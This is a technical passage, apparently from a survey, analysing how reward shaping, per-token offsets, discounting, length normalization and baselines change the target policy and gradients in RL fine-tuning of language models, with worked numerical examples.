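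Discounts can also fail to match. If both the shaping rewards and the training objective use the same γ, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and a zero end potential still removes the first term. But suppose an engineer copies the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99 into a program that adds up rewards without a discount. With a zero end potential, the sum is

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})]

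The second part grows with response length. If every partial response has a potential of 0.5, the penalty is 0.045 for the 10-token answer A and 0.195 for the 40-token answer B. At β = 0.5, this difference multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.35. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the penalty would be about 50, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the objective is discounted but the shaping formula is not, positive potentials add a bonus instead.

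Many intermediate rewards are not derived from a potential function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes shaping rewards written by a language model and does not claim that they preserve the optimal policy, because nothing forces them into the required form. A bonus for each step is particularly risky because the learner can collect more of it by delaying the end. A language model can't return to an earlier partial response, so it can't collect rewards by repeatedly visiting the same states, but if it earns 0.1 for every approved reasoning step, it can keep adding steps. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which behavior earns the most.

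### Potentials that change during training

Engineers often want to improve the potential as training proceeds. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that allows this. If Φ_k is the potential in use at step k, the shaping reward has to be

γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The next step then subtracts Φ_{k+1}(s′), the same quantity that this step added, so the terms still cancel.

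The potential terms stop cancelling if the program mixes versions of the potential network. Suppose it uses a stored, older potential for the state before each token but computes the potential after the token with a newer network. If the newer network scores every partial response 0.02 higher, the errors add up to 0.18 for a 10-token response and 0.78 for a 40-token one. At β = 0.5, the difference of 0.6 more than triples the odds of the longer response relative to the shorter one.

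Recomputing every potential with the same version avoids the problem. Müller and Kudenko (2026) do this for simulated robots in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They train the potential on a small vision-language model's judgments about which of two images shows more progress, and they recompute the shaping rewards for all stored data each time they retrain it. For text, each version of the potential then adds a different prompt offset, which doesn't affect the target policy. Bahrpeyma notes that the learner still faces a sequence of different problems, which can make optimization harder even though the problems share a solution.

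### Using shaping rewards as token advantages

The proof is about total rewards, so the training program has to add the shaping rewards up. In a policy-gradient method, the usual signal for each token is the sum of all rewards from that token onward. If the original reward R arrives at the end, the shaped sum from state s_t is

R − Φ(s_t)

The potential has become a baseline that depends only on the text before the next token, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

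Some programs instead use each token's shaping reward as its advantage, ignoring everything that happens later. Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.5 and the model can start with either of two tokens. The first leads to a correct answer 80 percent of the time but has a potential of 0.3. The second leads to a correct answer 20 percent of the time but has a potential of 0.6.

| First token | Chance of a correct answer | Potential | Average advantage with future rewards | Shaping reward alone |
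|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Second option | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The direct method pushes the model toward the worse token. It would give the right advantages if the potentials were 0.8 and 0.2, the current model's true chances of success. A learned potential is rarely that accurate, and the theorem's guarantee for arbitrary potentials does not apply to this method.

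If the potential is zero at the end of the response, shaping has no effect on training in standard GRPO. It adds the same amount, −Φ(x), to the total reward of every response to prompt x, and subtracting the group average removes it. The shaping rewards therefore do no harm, but they also don't help distinguish good tokens from bad ones, because standard GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage.

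### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a research note that first appeared in 2003, explains how shaping can change the speed of learning without changing its destination. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a) of the future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step with reward r, the program adjusts the estimate in proportion to the error

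r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards and another does not, but the second starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate. The shaped learner's error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the shaping reward. The other learner's error contains the same two terms because of its starting estimates. Given the same experiences, both learners therefore make identical adjustments throughout training.

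They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates in a state, because adding Φ(s) to every action's estimate in that state does not change those differences. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, where adjusting one estimate also changes others.

A potential is therefore a set of initial guesses about future reward, and good guesses make learning easier. Klassen notes that if Φ equals the best achievable future reward, the shaped problem has a best future reward of zero everywhere, which makes it easy to learn. Poor guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora cites results showing that when a task has a single goal and the starting estimates are too low, the time to find that goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

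The experimental evidence that potential-based shaping speeds up learning is mixed. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports substantial reductions in learning time. In some of its tests, described by Klassen, a learner crosses a grid and the potential estimates the number of steps remaining. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginally faster learning for a simulated running robot. The main benefit was that potential-based rewards were much easier to tune than ordinary shaping rewards, plausibly because, by the theorem, a badly chosen weight on a potential-based reward cannot change the optimal policy.

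Müller and Kudenko argue that an inaccurate potential only slows learning. It does leave the optimal policy unchanged, but training budgets are finite, and a model that learns too slowly will still be worse when training stops. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that when data is limited, a reward shift that is harmless in theory can make a learner more conservative or more willing to try unfamiliar actions.

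A similar equivalence holds for PPO with a critic. The critic's error at one token is r + V(s′) − V(s), where V is its prediction of future reward. With shaping, the error becomes

r + [V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

so shaping has the same immediate effect as adding Φ to the critic's predictions. As the critic learns to predict the shaped rewards, its predictions fall by Φ, and the two contributions cancel.

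The potential's effect on training depends on how PPO combines the temporal-difference errors. It usually gives the current token's error a weight of 1 and later errors weights of λ, λ² and so on. At λ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel and the potential acts only as a baseline. At λ = 0, PPO uses only the current error, so a wrong potential can bias the update, as in the example with two first tokens. Values in between give a smaller bias. In both cases, the bias fades if the critic learns to compensate for the potential. A change that preserves the target policy can therefore still alter PPO's expected gradient.

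### DPO at the level of tokens

One potential is especially informative for KL-regularized training. Let V*(s) be the optimal future value of a partial response, after subtracting the KL penalty. For a prompt, V*(x) = β log Z(x), and for a finished response it is zero. Using V* as the potential turns the reward r for a token into

r + V*(s′) − V*(s) = β log [π*(token|s) / π_ref(token|s)]

If the next token leads to better continuations than average, V* rises, and the target policy makes that token more likely than the reference policy does, by exactly the amount the equation gives. Over a complete response, the right-hand side sums to the original reward minus β log Z(x), which is the reward that DPO selects from its equivalence class.

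Rafailov and colleagues use this equation in the 2024 paper to reinterpret DPO. They treat each token as an action and group rewards that differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s), rather than by a prompt offset. Theorem 1 of the paper states that every such group consistent with the Bradley-Terry model contains a per-token reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). This freedom has a source inside the model, since adding the same number to the scores of all possible next tokens does not change their probabilities. That number can serve as a potential.

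The paper concludes that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward. However, DPO can't recover the token rewards behind people's judgments from comparisons of complete responses, because these depend only on each response's total reward and not on how that total is divided among the tokens. DPO divides the total so that each token's reward matches the change in its probability.

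That division can still be useful. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts with DPO. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards changed at the erroneous words and stayed similar elsewhere, although DPO had seen only preferences between whole summaries. The paper presents this as a qualitative example, so it does not establish how reliably DPO locates errors.

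A second test used the equation to guide text generation. If the rewards include β log π_ref, the partial response with the best prospects is the one to which the trained model assigns the highest probability. Keeping the five most likely partial responses at each step raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the share fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of over-optimization. Shaping does not correct flaws in a learned reward, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

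### A length predictor as a potential

*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a potential that estimates how much of a response remains. The potential is a network trained to predict −(1 − γ^n), where n is the number of tokens still to come. With γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.33 when 40 tokens remain, −0.10 when 10 remain, and 0 at the end. Training requires no human labels because n can be counted in each sampled response. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, predicted the length of mathematics answers from the prompt alone with an average relative error of 9.8 percent.

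The paper distinguishes two uses of this network in reinforcement learning. One penalizes every token, which deliberately changes the objective. Such penalties can reduce accuracy. For comparison, the researchers tested ART, a model that another group had trained with a length penalty. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, ART averaged 5,599 tokens per response with 51 percent accuracy, compared with 6,595 tokens and 60 percent for the model it started from.

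The other use is potential-based shaping. A token that brings the predicted end closer receives a positive shaping reward, and a token that leads to a longer continuation receives a smaller or negative one. The shaping rewards over a response still sum to an offset that depends only on the prompt, so they do not make the target policy's responses shorter. Zhang and colleagues state the conditions for this: the end token has a potential of zero, shaping and training use the same discount, and the network stays frozen during training.

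The discount condition is easy to miss here because the network that learned Φ has its own discount, γ = 0.99. In training without a discount, the correct shaping reward is still Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If an engineer also puts 0.99 into the shaping formula, the leftover term is positive because all the potentials are negative. With accurate predictions, this term adds about 0.004 to the reward of a 10-token response, 0.07 to that of a 40-token response, and 9 to that of a 1,000-token response. The shaping reward, which was meant to mark progress toward the end, would then reward the model for writing longer responses.

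Zhang and colleagues did not train any model with this shaping reward, so its effect on learning is unknown. The analysis of shaping as a head start gives some reason to doubt that it would help. A good potential approximates future reward, but when the reward is for a correct answer, the number of remaining tokens may be a poor guide to it, because a long derivation can be on course for the right answer and a response that is about to end can be wrong.

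## Constants paid per token and responses of different length

If every episode of a task lasts 100 steps, adding 0.01 to the reward for each step adds 1 to every total. That is a prompt offset, so it changes nothing. A language model decides when to stop, however, so a per-token offset c adds c|y| to the reward of a response with |y| tokens, and longer responses gain more. If π* is the target policy without the offset, the new target is proportional to

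π*(y|x) × exp(c|y|/β)

In the three-response example, where β is 0.5, one hundredth of a point per token has a visible effect:

| Offset per token | A (correct, 10 tokens) | B (correct, 40 tokens) | C (wrong, 20 tokens) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.119 | 27.0 |
| +0.01 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.100 | 30.8 |
| −0.01 | 0.476 | 0.392 | 0.132 | 23.1 |

The positive offset moves probability to B, which is no more correct than A. The negative offset favors A, but it also makes the wrong answer more likely. Differentiating the target with respect to c shows why:

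d log π_c(y|x) / dc = (|y| − average length) / β

A small penalty per token therefore raises the probability of every response shorter than the current average, whether it is right or wrong. The average is 27 tokens, so C, which has 20, becomes more likely.

The average response length increases with the per-token offset at a rate equal to the variance of the lengths divided by β. If lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens and β is 0.05, an offset of 0.00001 per token lengthens the average response by about 200 tokens.

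### How these offsets get into a reward

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a grid world. The reward is -1 per step until the learner reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal.

A reward fitted to human choices can contain such a constant by accident. If people compare two segments of equal length, and the fit assumes that they prefer the one with the higher total reward, a constant per step cancels from every comparison, just as a prompt offset does, so the comparisons don't determine it. Knox and colleagues found that this method performed catastrophically in grid worlds whose episodes could end at different times, unless they corrected for the constant. The problem usually doesn't arise with reward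 models for text, because they give one score to a whole response, which makes the undetermined constant a prompt offset, but it can arise with a model that scores separate reasoning steps.

It also matters where a program adds the constant. In the standard PPO setup that *Back to Basics* (2024) describes, the reward model's score is added only at the end token, and every other token has only a KL term. A constant added to the score counts once per response, while a constant added to the list of token rewards counts |y| times. Subtracting the average of that list looks like routine normalization and adds a constant of the second kind. At the start of training in the three-response example, the expected reward is 0.5 and the average length is 24 tokens, so the subtraction lowers each token's reward by about 0.021.

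Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Self-Rewarding PPO*. They rewarded each token with the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under a fine-tuned model to its probability under the pretrained original. Almost every token's reward was non-negative, and the responses grew longer and worse. When they instead gave the sum of these rewards at the end token, the responses stopped getting longer. They concluded that this change had removed the incentive to write more.

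That explanation is incomplete. Both schemes give any response the same total reward, so they have the same target policy. The difference must lie in how PPO assigned credit. With λ = 0.95, the setting in these experiments, a reward 100 tokens ahead has a direct weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and the rest of the signal depends on the critic. The objective probably still favored longer responses, but little of that incentive reached individual tokens. With λ = 1 or a more accurate critic, the growth in length could return.

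Bonuses for particular tokens cause a similar problem. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a model that is rewarded for using special functional tokens to reason about images. When the researchers removed a penalty for overuse, the model earned more reward by producing up to 18.7 of these tokens per response, and its average accuracy on the BLINK visual benchmark fell from 51.3 to 47.0 percent.

### When no optimum exists

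A positive offset can be large enough that no policy is optimal. Suppose the reference policy stops with probability h at every token, so that a response has exactly n tokens with probability h(1 − h)^(n−1). If the offset is the only reward, the normalizing sum is

Z = Σ_n h(1 − h)^(n−1) exp(cn/β)

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by exp(c/β)(1 − h). The sum is finite only if this factor is below 1, which means

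c < −β log(1 − h) ≈ βh

For h = 0.01 and β = 0.05, c must stay below about 0.0005. Adding a bounded reward for correctness does not change this limit, because it multiplies each term by a bounded factor.

The limit is the KL penalty for ruling out the end token at one position, β log[1/(1 − h)], which is about 0.0005 here. If the offset is larger than this, each additional token adds more reward than penalty. For any policy, another that writes longer responses then has a higher J, so J has no maximum.

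Below the limit, the target policy stops with probability 1 − exp(c/β)(1 − h) at each token, and its average length rises steeply as c approaches the limit:

| Offset per token | Average length under the target policy |
|---|---|
| −0.0005 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.0002 | 166 |
| 0.0004 | 488 |
| 0.0005 | about 19,900 |
| 0.00051 | no optimum |

A real model's chance of stopping depends on what it has written so far. Bierkens and Kappen (2011), in *KL-learning*, study the general problem of moving between states under a KL penalty. They multiply each reference transition probability by an exponential of the reward for that transition, as in the formula for Z, and arrange the products in a matrix. For text, the sum is finite if the part of the matrix covering unfinished responses has a largest eigenvalue below 1. In the example with constant h, there is effectively one unfinished state, and the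 eigenvalue is exp(c/β)(1 − h).

The text least likely to end therefore determines how large c can be. If the reference policy sometimes falls into a repetitive loop where it stops with probability 0.00001 per token, c must stay below about 0.0000005, no matter how rarely the policy enters the loop.

Malladi (2024) raises the same issue for DPO in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, a Princeton post. DPO's derivation divides by Z, which may not exist unless responses have a maximum length or the reward decays with length. Malladi adds that a model can assign a tiny probability to each of many endless strings, which together can take a large amount of probability away from responses that finish.

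Requiring rewards to decay is stricter than necessary. If the reference policy always finishes eventually and no reward exceeds R, then Z is at most exp(R/β). A reward of 1 for a correct answer therefore keeps Z finite, however long the responses are. Z can become infinite when rewards keep growing with length, and Malladi notes that scores from language models used as judges usually rise with length, for some models linearly.

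### Maximum lengths and missing end tokens

In practice, training programs impose a token limit, so the sum has finitely many terms and an optimum always exists, but it can be a bad one. With h = 0.01 and β = 0.05 again, an offset of 0.001 (about twice the largest safe value), and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the target policy's responses average about 950 tokens. About half of them reach the limit, compared with one in 23,000 under the reference policy. Raising the limit to 2,000 raises the average to about 1,950, so the token limit, rather than the KL penalty, now determines the length.

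A length limit also requires a rule for scoring responses that it cuts off. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) defines the task so that the checker scores whatever the model has written when it reaches the limit.

Another option is a fixed penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reconstructs the code of an early summarization project, in which the model generated 48 tokens and the program discarded everything after the first end token. Without an end token, the program probably replaced the score with −1. The reward model had learned to score text only at the end token, so its output for an unfinished summary was meaningless. The penalty also encouraged short summaries.

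Unlike a per-token penalty, a fixed reward for unfinished responses does not change the odds between any two finished responses. But it makes the reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt affect the result. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, unfinished responses score −1, and β = 0.5. The score of −1 multiplies the odds of an unfinished response against a wrong answer by e⁻², or about 0.14. If the offset is 3 points lower, correct answers score −2 and wrong ones −3, while unfinished responses still score −1. Unfinished responses now have the highest score, and their odds against a correct answer rise by a factor of 7.4.

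*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any run that does not reach its stop condition. Finished runs receive a score from a rubric, minus 0.6 if the reasoning is empty. A finished run with empty reasoning and a rubric score below 0.1 therefore gets a lower reward than one that runs out of tokens.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes two alternatives from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One drops unfinished responses from the loss, on the grounds that a low reward would also discourage good tokens that came before the cutoff. Apart from the overall size of the update, dropping a response is equivalent to giving it an advantage of zero, or a reward equal to the baseline. On a hard prompt where the average reward is 0.1, an unfinished response therefore effectively receives a reward of 0.1, more than a wrong answer. The other subtracts a penalty that grows linearly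 from zero at a chosen length to its full size at the limit. This acts as a negative per-token offset that begins at the chosen length, so the relative odds of shorter responses do not change.

Training can also target the end token directly. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that cut verified solutions just after the final answer and added a loss that pushed the model to stop there. Adding this loss shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's responses by an average of 2,979 tokens but lowered its accuracy by 4.65 percentage points. Training on concise rewrites of correct solutions reduced accuracy much less.

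### Discounts and averages

Discounting, and dividing the reward or KL term by length, also make the objective depend on length. In the three-response example, they give these target probabilities:

| Change | A (correct, 10 tokens) | B (correct, 40 tokens) | C (wrong, 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.119 |
| Discount of 0.99, rewards 1 and 0 | 0.426 | 0.399 | 0.175 |
| Discount of 0.99, rewards 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.380 | 0.450 | 0.170 |
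| Reward divided by length | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.472 |
| KL term divided by length, β = 12 | 0.120 | 0.787 | 0.093 |

Discounting replaces the final reward r with γ^|y| r. When γ is close to 1, γ^|y| is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)|y|, so Ayoub and colleagues interpret the discount as a small penalty per token. But the penalty applies only to correct answers, since the reward for a wrong answer is zero at any length. C therefore gains more from a discount of 0.99 than from an offset of −0.01, which raised it only to 0.132.

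The third row of the table shows that a prompt offset is no longer harmless under discounting. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes a wrong answer's reward negative, and discounting then penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. Discounting can also give an optimum to a reward that otherwise has none. If each token adds c to the reward and the program discounts those additions too, their sum can never exceed c/(1 − γ).

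Ayoub and colleagues prove that discounting need not cost any accuracy. If p is a policy's chance of success and L the average length of its successful responses, its expected discounted reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

For γ close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest accuracy p and, among policies tied on p, the shortest successful responses (lowest L). This result applies when only the reward is maximized. With a KL penalty at a fixed β, the target policy spreads its probability over many responses, and any discount shifts some of it. In the example, the discount lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.881 to 0.825.

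Their experiments did use a KL penalty, and accuracy mostly held steady. On the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's responses from 218 tokens to 170 while accuracy stayed at 91.1 percent. On harder olympiad problems, Phi-4's responses shortened from 1,060 tokens to 708, and its accuracy fell from 36.9 to 35.7 percent. For each model, the researchers had chosen the discount that gave the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The results therefore show only that a suitable γ exists, and stronger discounts reduced accuracy.

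They discounted only the reasoning tokens because discounting the whole response lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percent, as the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also warn that a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. To prevent this, they use a KL penalty toward a reference policy that they periodically reset to the current model. As with other resets, the effect of the reward compounds from one round to the next, so the penalty slows the shortening but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

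Dividing the reward by |y| has the opposite weakness to adding up token rewards. A per-token offset becomes the harmless constant c|y|/|y| = c, but a prompt offset f becomes f/|y|, which varies with response length. Adding 3 to every reward in the example before dividing gives 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.15 for C, so the wrong answer C scores higher than the correct answer B. Malladi justifies the division for a judge whose score is a response's quality multiplied by its length. A checker that gives 1 for any correct answer doesn't have this length bias, so the division only weakens its reward, by a factor of 10 for A and 40 for B. In the example, the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.472, close to its original 0.5.

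Dividing the KL term by length changes the objective to

E[ r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

Its maximizer is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( |y|(r(x,y) − μ)/β − 1 )

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response now has its own KL coefficient, β/|y|, so drifting toward long responses is cheap. The table uses β = 12 because it gives a 24-token response the usual coefficient of 0.5. B becomes more than six times as likely as A, although their rewards are equal.

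Even with every reward at zero, this penalty favors longer responses, and the optimum raises B from 0.3 to about 0.5. The averaged term is not a divergence and can be negative. A policy lowers it by making long responses more likely and short ones less likely, because the log-ratio has less weight in long responses. Averaging the exact KL divergence at each token avoids negative values but still penalizes drift less in longer responses.

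### Length-normalized preference scores

Some preference-training methods also divide by length. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference policy, scores a response by its average log-probability per token. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − m )

where m is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Without the division, a long response would have a low score simply because it has more log-probabilities to add up. The division also removes per-token offsets: adding c to every token's log-probability raises both averages by c, which cancels.

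*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan et al., 2024) argues that this normalization can teach a model to cut poor responses short. Language models tend to find later tokens easier to predict than earlier ones, because the text so far narrows down what can follow. The average log-probability per token rose with length in the paper's measurements on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Suppose a rejected response has token log-probabilities of −3, −2, −1 and −1. Its average is −1.75, but the average of its first two tokens is −2.5. Cutting the response to those two tokens therefore lowers its score and the loss, although the content is no better. The paper notes that the pattern can fail for incoherent text or unfamiliar subjects.

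The formal argument is incomplete because it shows only that the loss would be lower if rejected responses were shorter. Training cannot shorten the responses in a fixed dataset and can only change the probabilities of their tokens. For a rejected response, the loss pushes down the probability of every token, including the end token, which by itself makes the model less likely to stop at that point. Any learned tendency to stop early must come from how these changes generalize to new text, so the evidence for it is experimental.

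Gupta and colleagues' method, REFA, adds a term to the loss that penalizes the end token's probability in proportion to how far a response falls short of the longest one for the same prompt. Strengthening this term made Mistral-7B's responses longer, and a moderate strength gave the best overall win rates against a comparison model. Training with SimPO also produced shorter responses than training with REFA. These results fit the explanation, but they cover the length of all responses after training and don't show whether the model had learned to truncate poor ones in particular. The comparison with SimPO is also confounded, because REFA learns from several preferred and rejected responses at once instead of a single pair.

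## Baselines with finite samples and old data

Adding a prompt offset to the reward changes neither the target policy nor the exact gradient. But training programs estimate the gradient from a few sampled responses, often generated by an older version of the model. An offset can change the noise in this estimate and the course of training, even when the current model generated the responses. If an older version generated them, the offset can also change the policy that training converges to.

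### Why the average gradient stays the same

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because its contribution, b(x)∇log π(y|x), averages to zero:

E[b(x)∇log π(y|x)] = b(x) Σ_y π(y|x) × ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = b(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

We could not move the baseline outside the sum if it depended on the sampled response, and if the response came from another model, the probability in front would not cancel the one in the denominator.

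Adding an offset f(x) to the reward is the same as subtracting a baseline of −f(x), so the proof covers both. The connection is old and appears in the name of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Lambert explains that part of the acronym stands for "offset reinforcement", the reward after the baseline is subtracted.

### An offset in a small batch

In the three-response example with one adjustable score per response, an offset f adds a simple quantity to the gradient for each score:

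f × (the response's share of the batch − its probability under the model)

Its average is zero because shares match probabilities on average, but they rarely match in a single batch. Suppose the model is at the reference policy and a batch of four contains A once and the wrong answer C three times:

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the batch | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
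| Probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient with rewards 1, 1, 0 | +0.200 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| Gradient with rewards 4, 4, 3 | +0.350 | −0.975 | +0.625 |

With the original rewards, the batch lowers C's score. After the engineer adds 3 to every reward, the same batch raises C's score sharply, because C happened to appear more often than expected. B's score falls because B did not appear. The next batch then comes from a model that is more likely to produce C, so one unlucky draw can affect later ones.

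The offset raises the variance of a one-sample gradient from 0.335 to about 8.5. The program would need about 25 times as many responses to get back to the original noise level.

A baseline can remove this noise if it tracks the offset. *Back to Basics* describes a baseline that is the moving average of all rewards during training. This removes an offset shared by every prompt, but not one that differs between prompts. If the reward model adds 0 on half the prompts and 3 on the others, the moving average leaves errors of −1.5 and +1.5. Averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt removes both kinds of offset.

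### Equal noise, different outcomes

A baseline affects training in ways other than changing the variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes it give the same variance. In the example, the minimizing baseline is about 0.69, and baselines of −0.31 and 1.69 both give a variance of 0.66. With −0.31, every response has a positive advantage, even C, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just sampled, whereas with 1.69 every advantage is negative and the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

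Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call these behaviors committal and non-committal in *Beyond variance reduction*. They tested both on a task with three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action less than 1 percent of the time. With a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance value, some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the second-best action. With a baseline 0.5 above it, every run reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs also got stuck with the minimum-variance baseline.

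They proved that this can happen with the minimum-variance baseline however small the step size, while training with a noisier baseline reaches the best action with probability 1. The proof is for the natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions cause very large updates. Their experiments showed similar patterns with ordinary policy gradients, which the theorem does not cover. Language model training usually uses ordinary gradients, so the result is better read as evidence of a risk early in training than as a prediction of permanent failure.

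*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) concludes that the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when the expected reward is used as a baseline, even though the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without it. The paper attributes the baseline's benefit to less aggressive updates.

### Leave-one-out and group means

With G responses to each prompt, we can estimate the expected reward without a critic. The leave-one-out baseline for response i is the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. This baseline does not depend on response i, so the proof applies and the expected gradient is unchanged.

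The group mean used in GRPO includes the response's own reward. If b_i is the leave-one-out baseline and r̄ the group mean, then r̄ = [r_i + (G − 1)b_i]/G, and so

r_i − r̄ = (1 − 1/G)(r_i − b_i)

In the earlier group of A, B, C and C, the leave-one-out advantages are +2/3 and −2/3. Using the group mean as the baseline instead shrinks them by 25 percent, to +1/2 and −1/2, and shrinks the expected reward gradient by the same factor.

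If the whole gradient shrinks, the only effect is a lower learning rate. But if the program adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, the penalty keeps its full size. The effective β is then βG/(G − 1). In the three-response example with β = 0.5, this noticeably changes the target when groups are small:

| Group size | Effective β | Target probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
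| 4 | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.571 | 0.148 |
| 16 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| 64 | 0.508 | 0.123 |
| Any size, leave-one-out | 0.500 | 0.119 |

These figures assume that the program does not also divide by the group's standard deviation. Changing the group size while keeping β fixed therefore also changes the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the advantages by G/(G − 1) corrects this. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) makes the same correction by dividing the sum over the group by G − 1 instead of G.

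Both baselines remove a prompt offset exactly, in every batch, because the offset raises a response's reward and its baseline by the same amount. Two runs that share a random seed and differ only in the offset therefore produce the same model, apart from rounding, which is the strongest of the three senses of preserved behavior.

### What an offset does with old data

Suppose an older policy μ wrote the responses, and the program uses them without correcting for the difference. It is then maximizing E_μ[r(x,y) log π(y|x)], where the average runs over the old responses. Adding c to the reward adds

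c E_μ[log π(y|x)]

The expectation is the average log-probability of the data, which ordinary supervised training maximizes. A positive c therefore makes the model imitate the old responses, both good and bad, and a negative c pushes it away from them. The effect is zero while π and μ are equal and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the data come from the reference policy and the model has reached the target probabilities of 0.352, 0.528 and 0.119. Without the KL term, the gradient for the wrong answer's score is −0.060. With c = 1 it becomes +0.321, so training makes the wrong answer more likely again. With c = −1 it becomes −0.440.

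An offset in the reward still cancels if the program subtracts the mean reward of the same group of old responses. An offset remains if there is no baseline, if the baseline is a fixed number, or if the engineer shifts the baseline after computing the mean.

The exact correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each response's update by π(y|x)/μ(y|x). This cancels μ in the expectation, so a baseline again leaves the average update unchanged. But a response's weight is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more likely under the new model, the weight is about 21,000, so a few long responses can dominate a batch.

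PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio. Before clipping, a constant offset is still harmless on average, because the weighted average of ∇log π over possible next tokens is zero whatever text came before. But the estimated gradient of the reward itself is biased, as Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. With clipping, the offset is no longer guaranteed to be harmless, because clipping drops some tokens from the sum depending on the sign of the advantage, and an offset can reverse that sign. Dividing each response's loss by its length can also make the offset matter, because it weights the tokens of short responses more heavily.

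### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the pull toward the data in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method has no importance weights or KL penalty, and uses the advantage r − V with a tunable baseline V. With rewards of 0 and 1, setting V = 0 gives supervised training on correct answers, while setting V = 1 trains only on incorrect answers, making them less likely.

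They worked out the policy that training converges to on a fixed set of data when every response has its own score. If V is below the data's average reward, each response's final probability is proportional to μ(y)(r(y) − V), minus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Applied to the three-response example, with data from the reference policy and an average reward of 0.5, this gives:

| Baseline V | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
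|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the baseline first removes the wrong answer and then begins to remove A, which is also correct. When the baseline V equals the average reward, all the probability goes to the response with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V), which may not be the one with the highest reward. Suppose three responses with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 make up 10, 60 and 30 percent of the data. The average reward is 0.58, and the products are 0.042, 0.132 and −0.174, so training converges to the second response. Yao and colleagues use a three-action example to make the same point about REINFORCE with a group mean.

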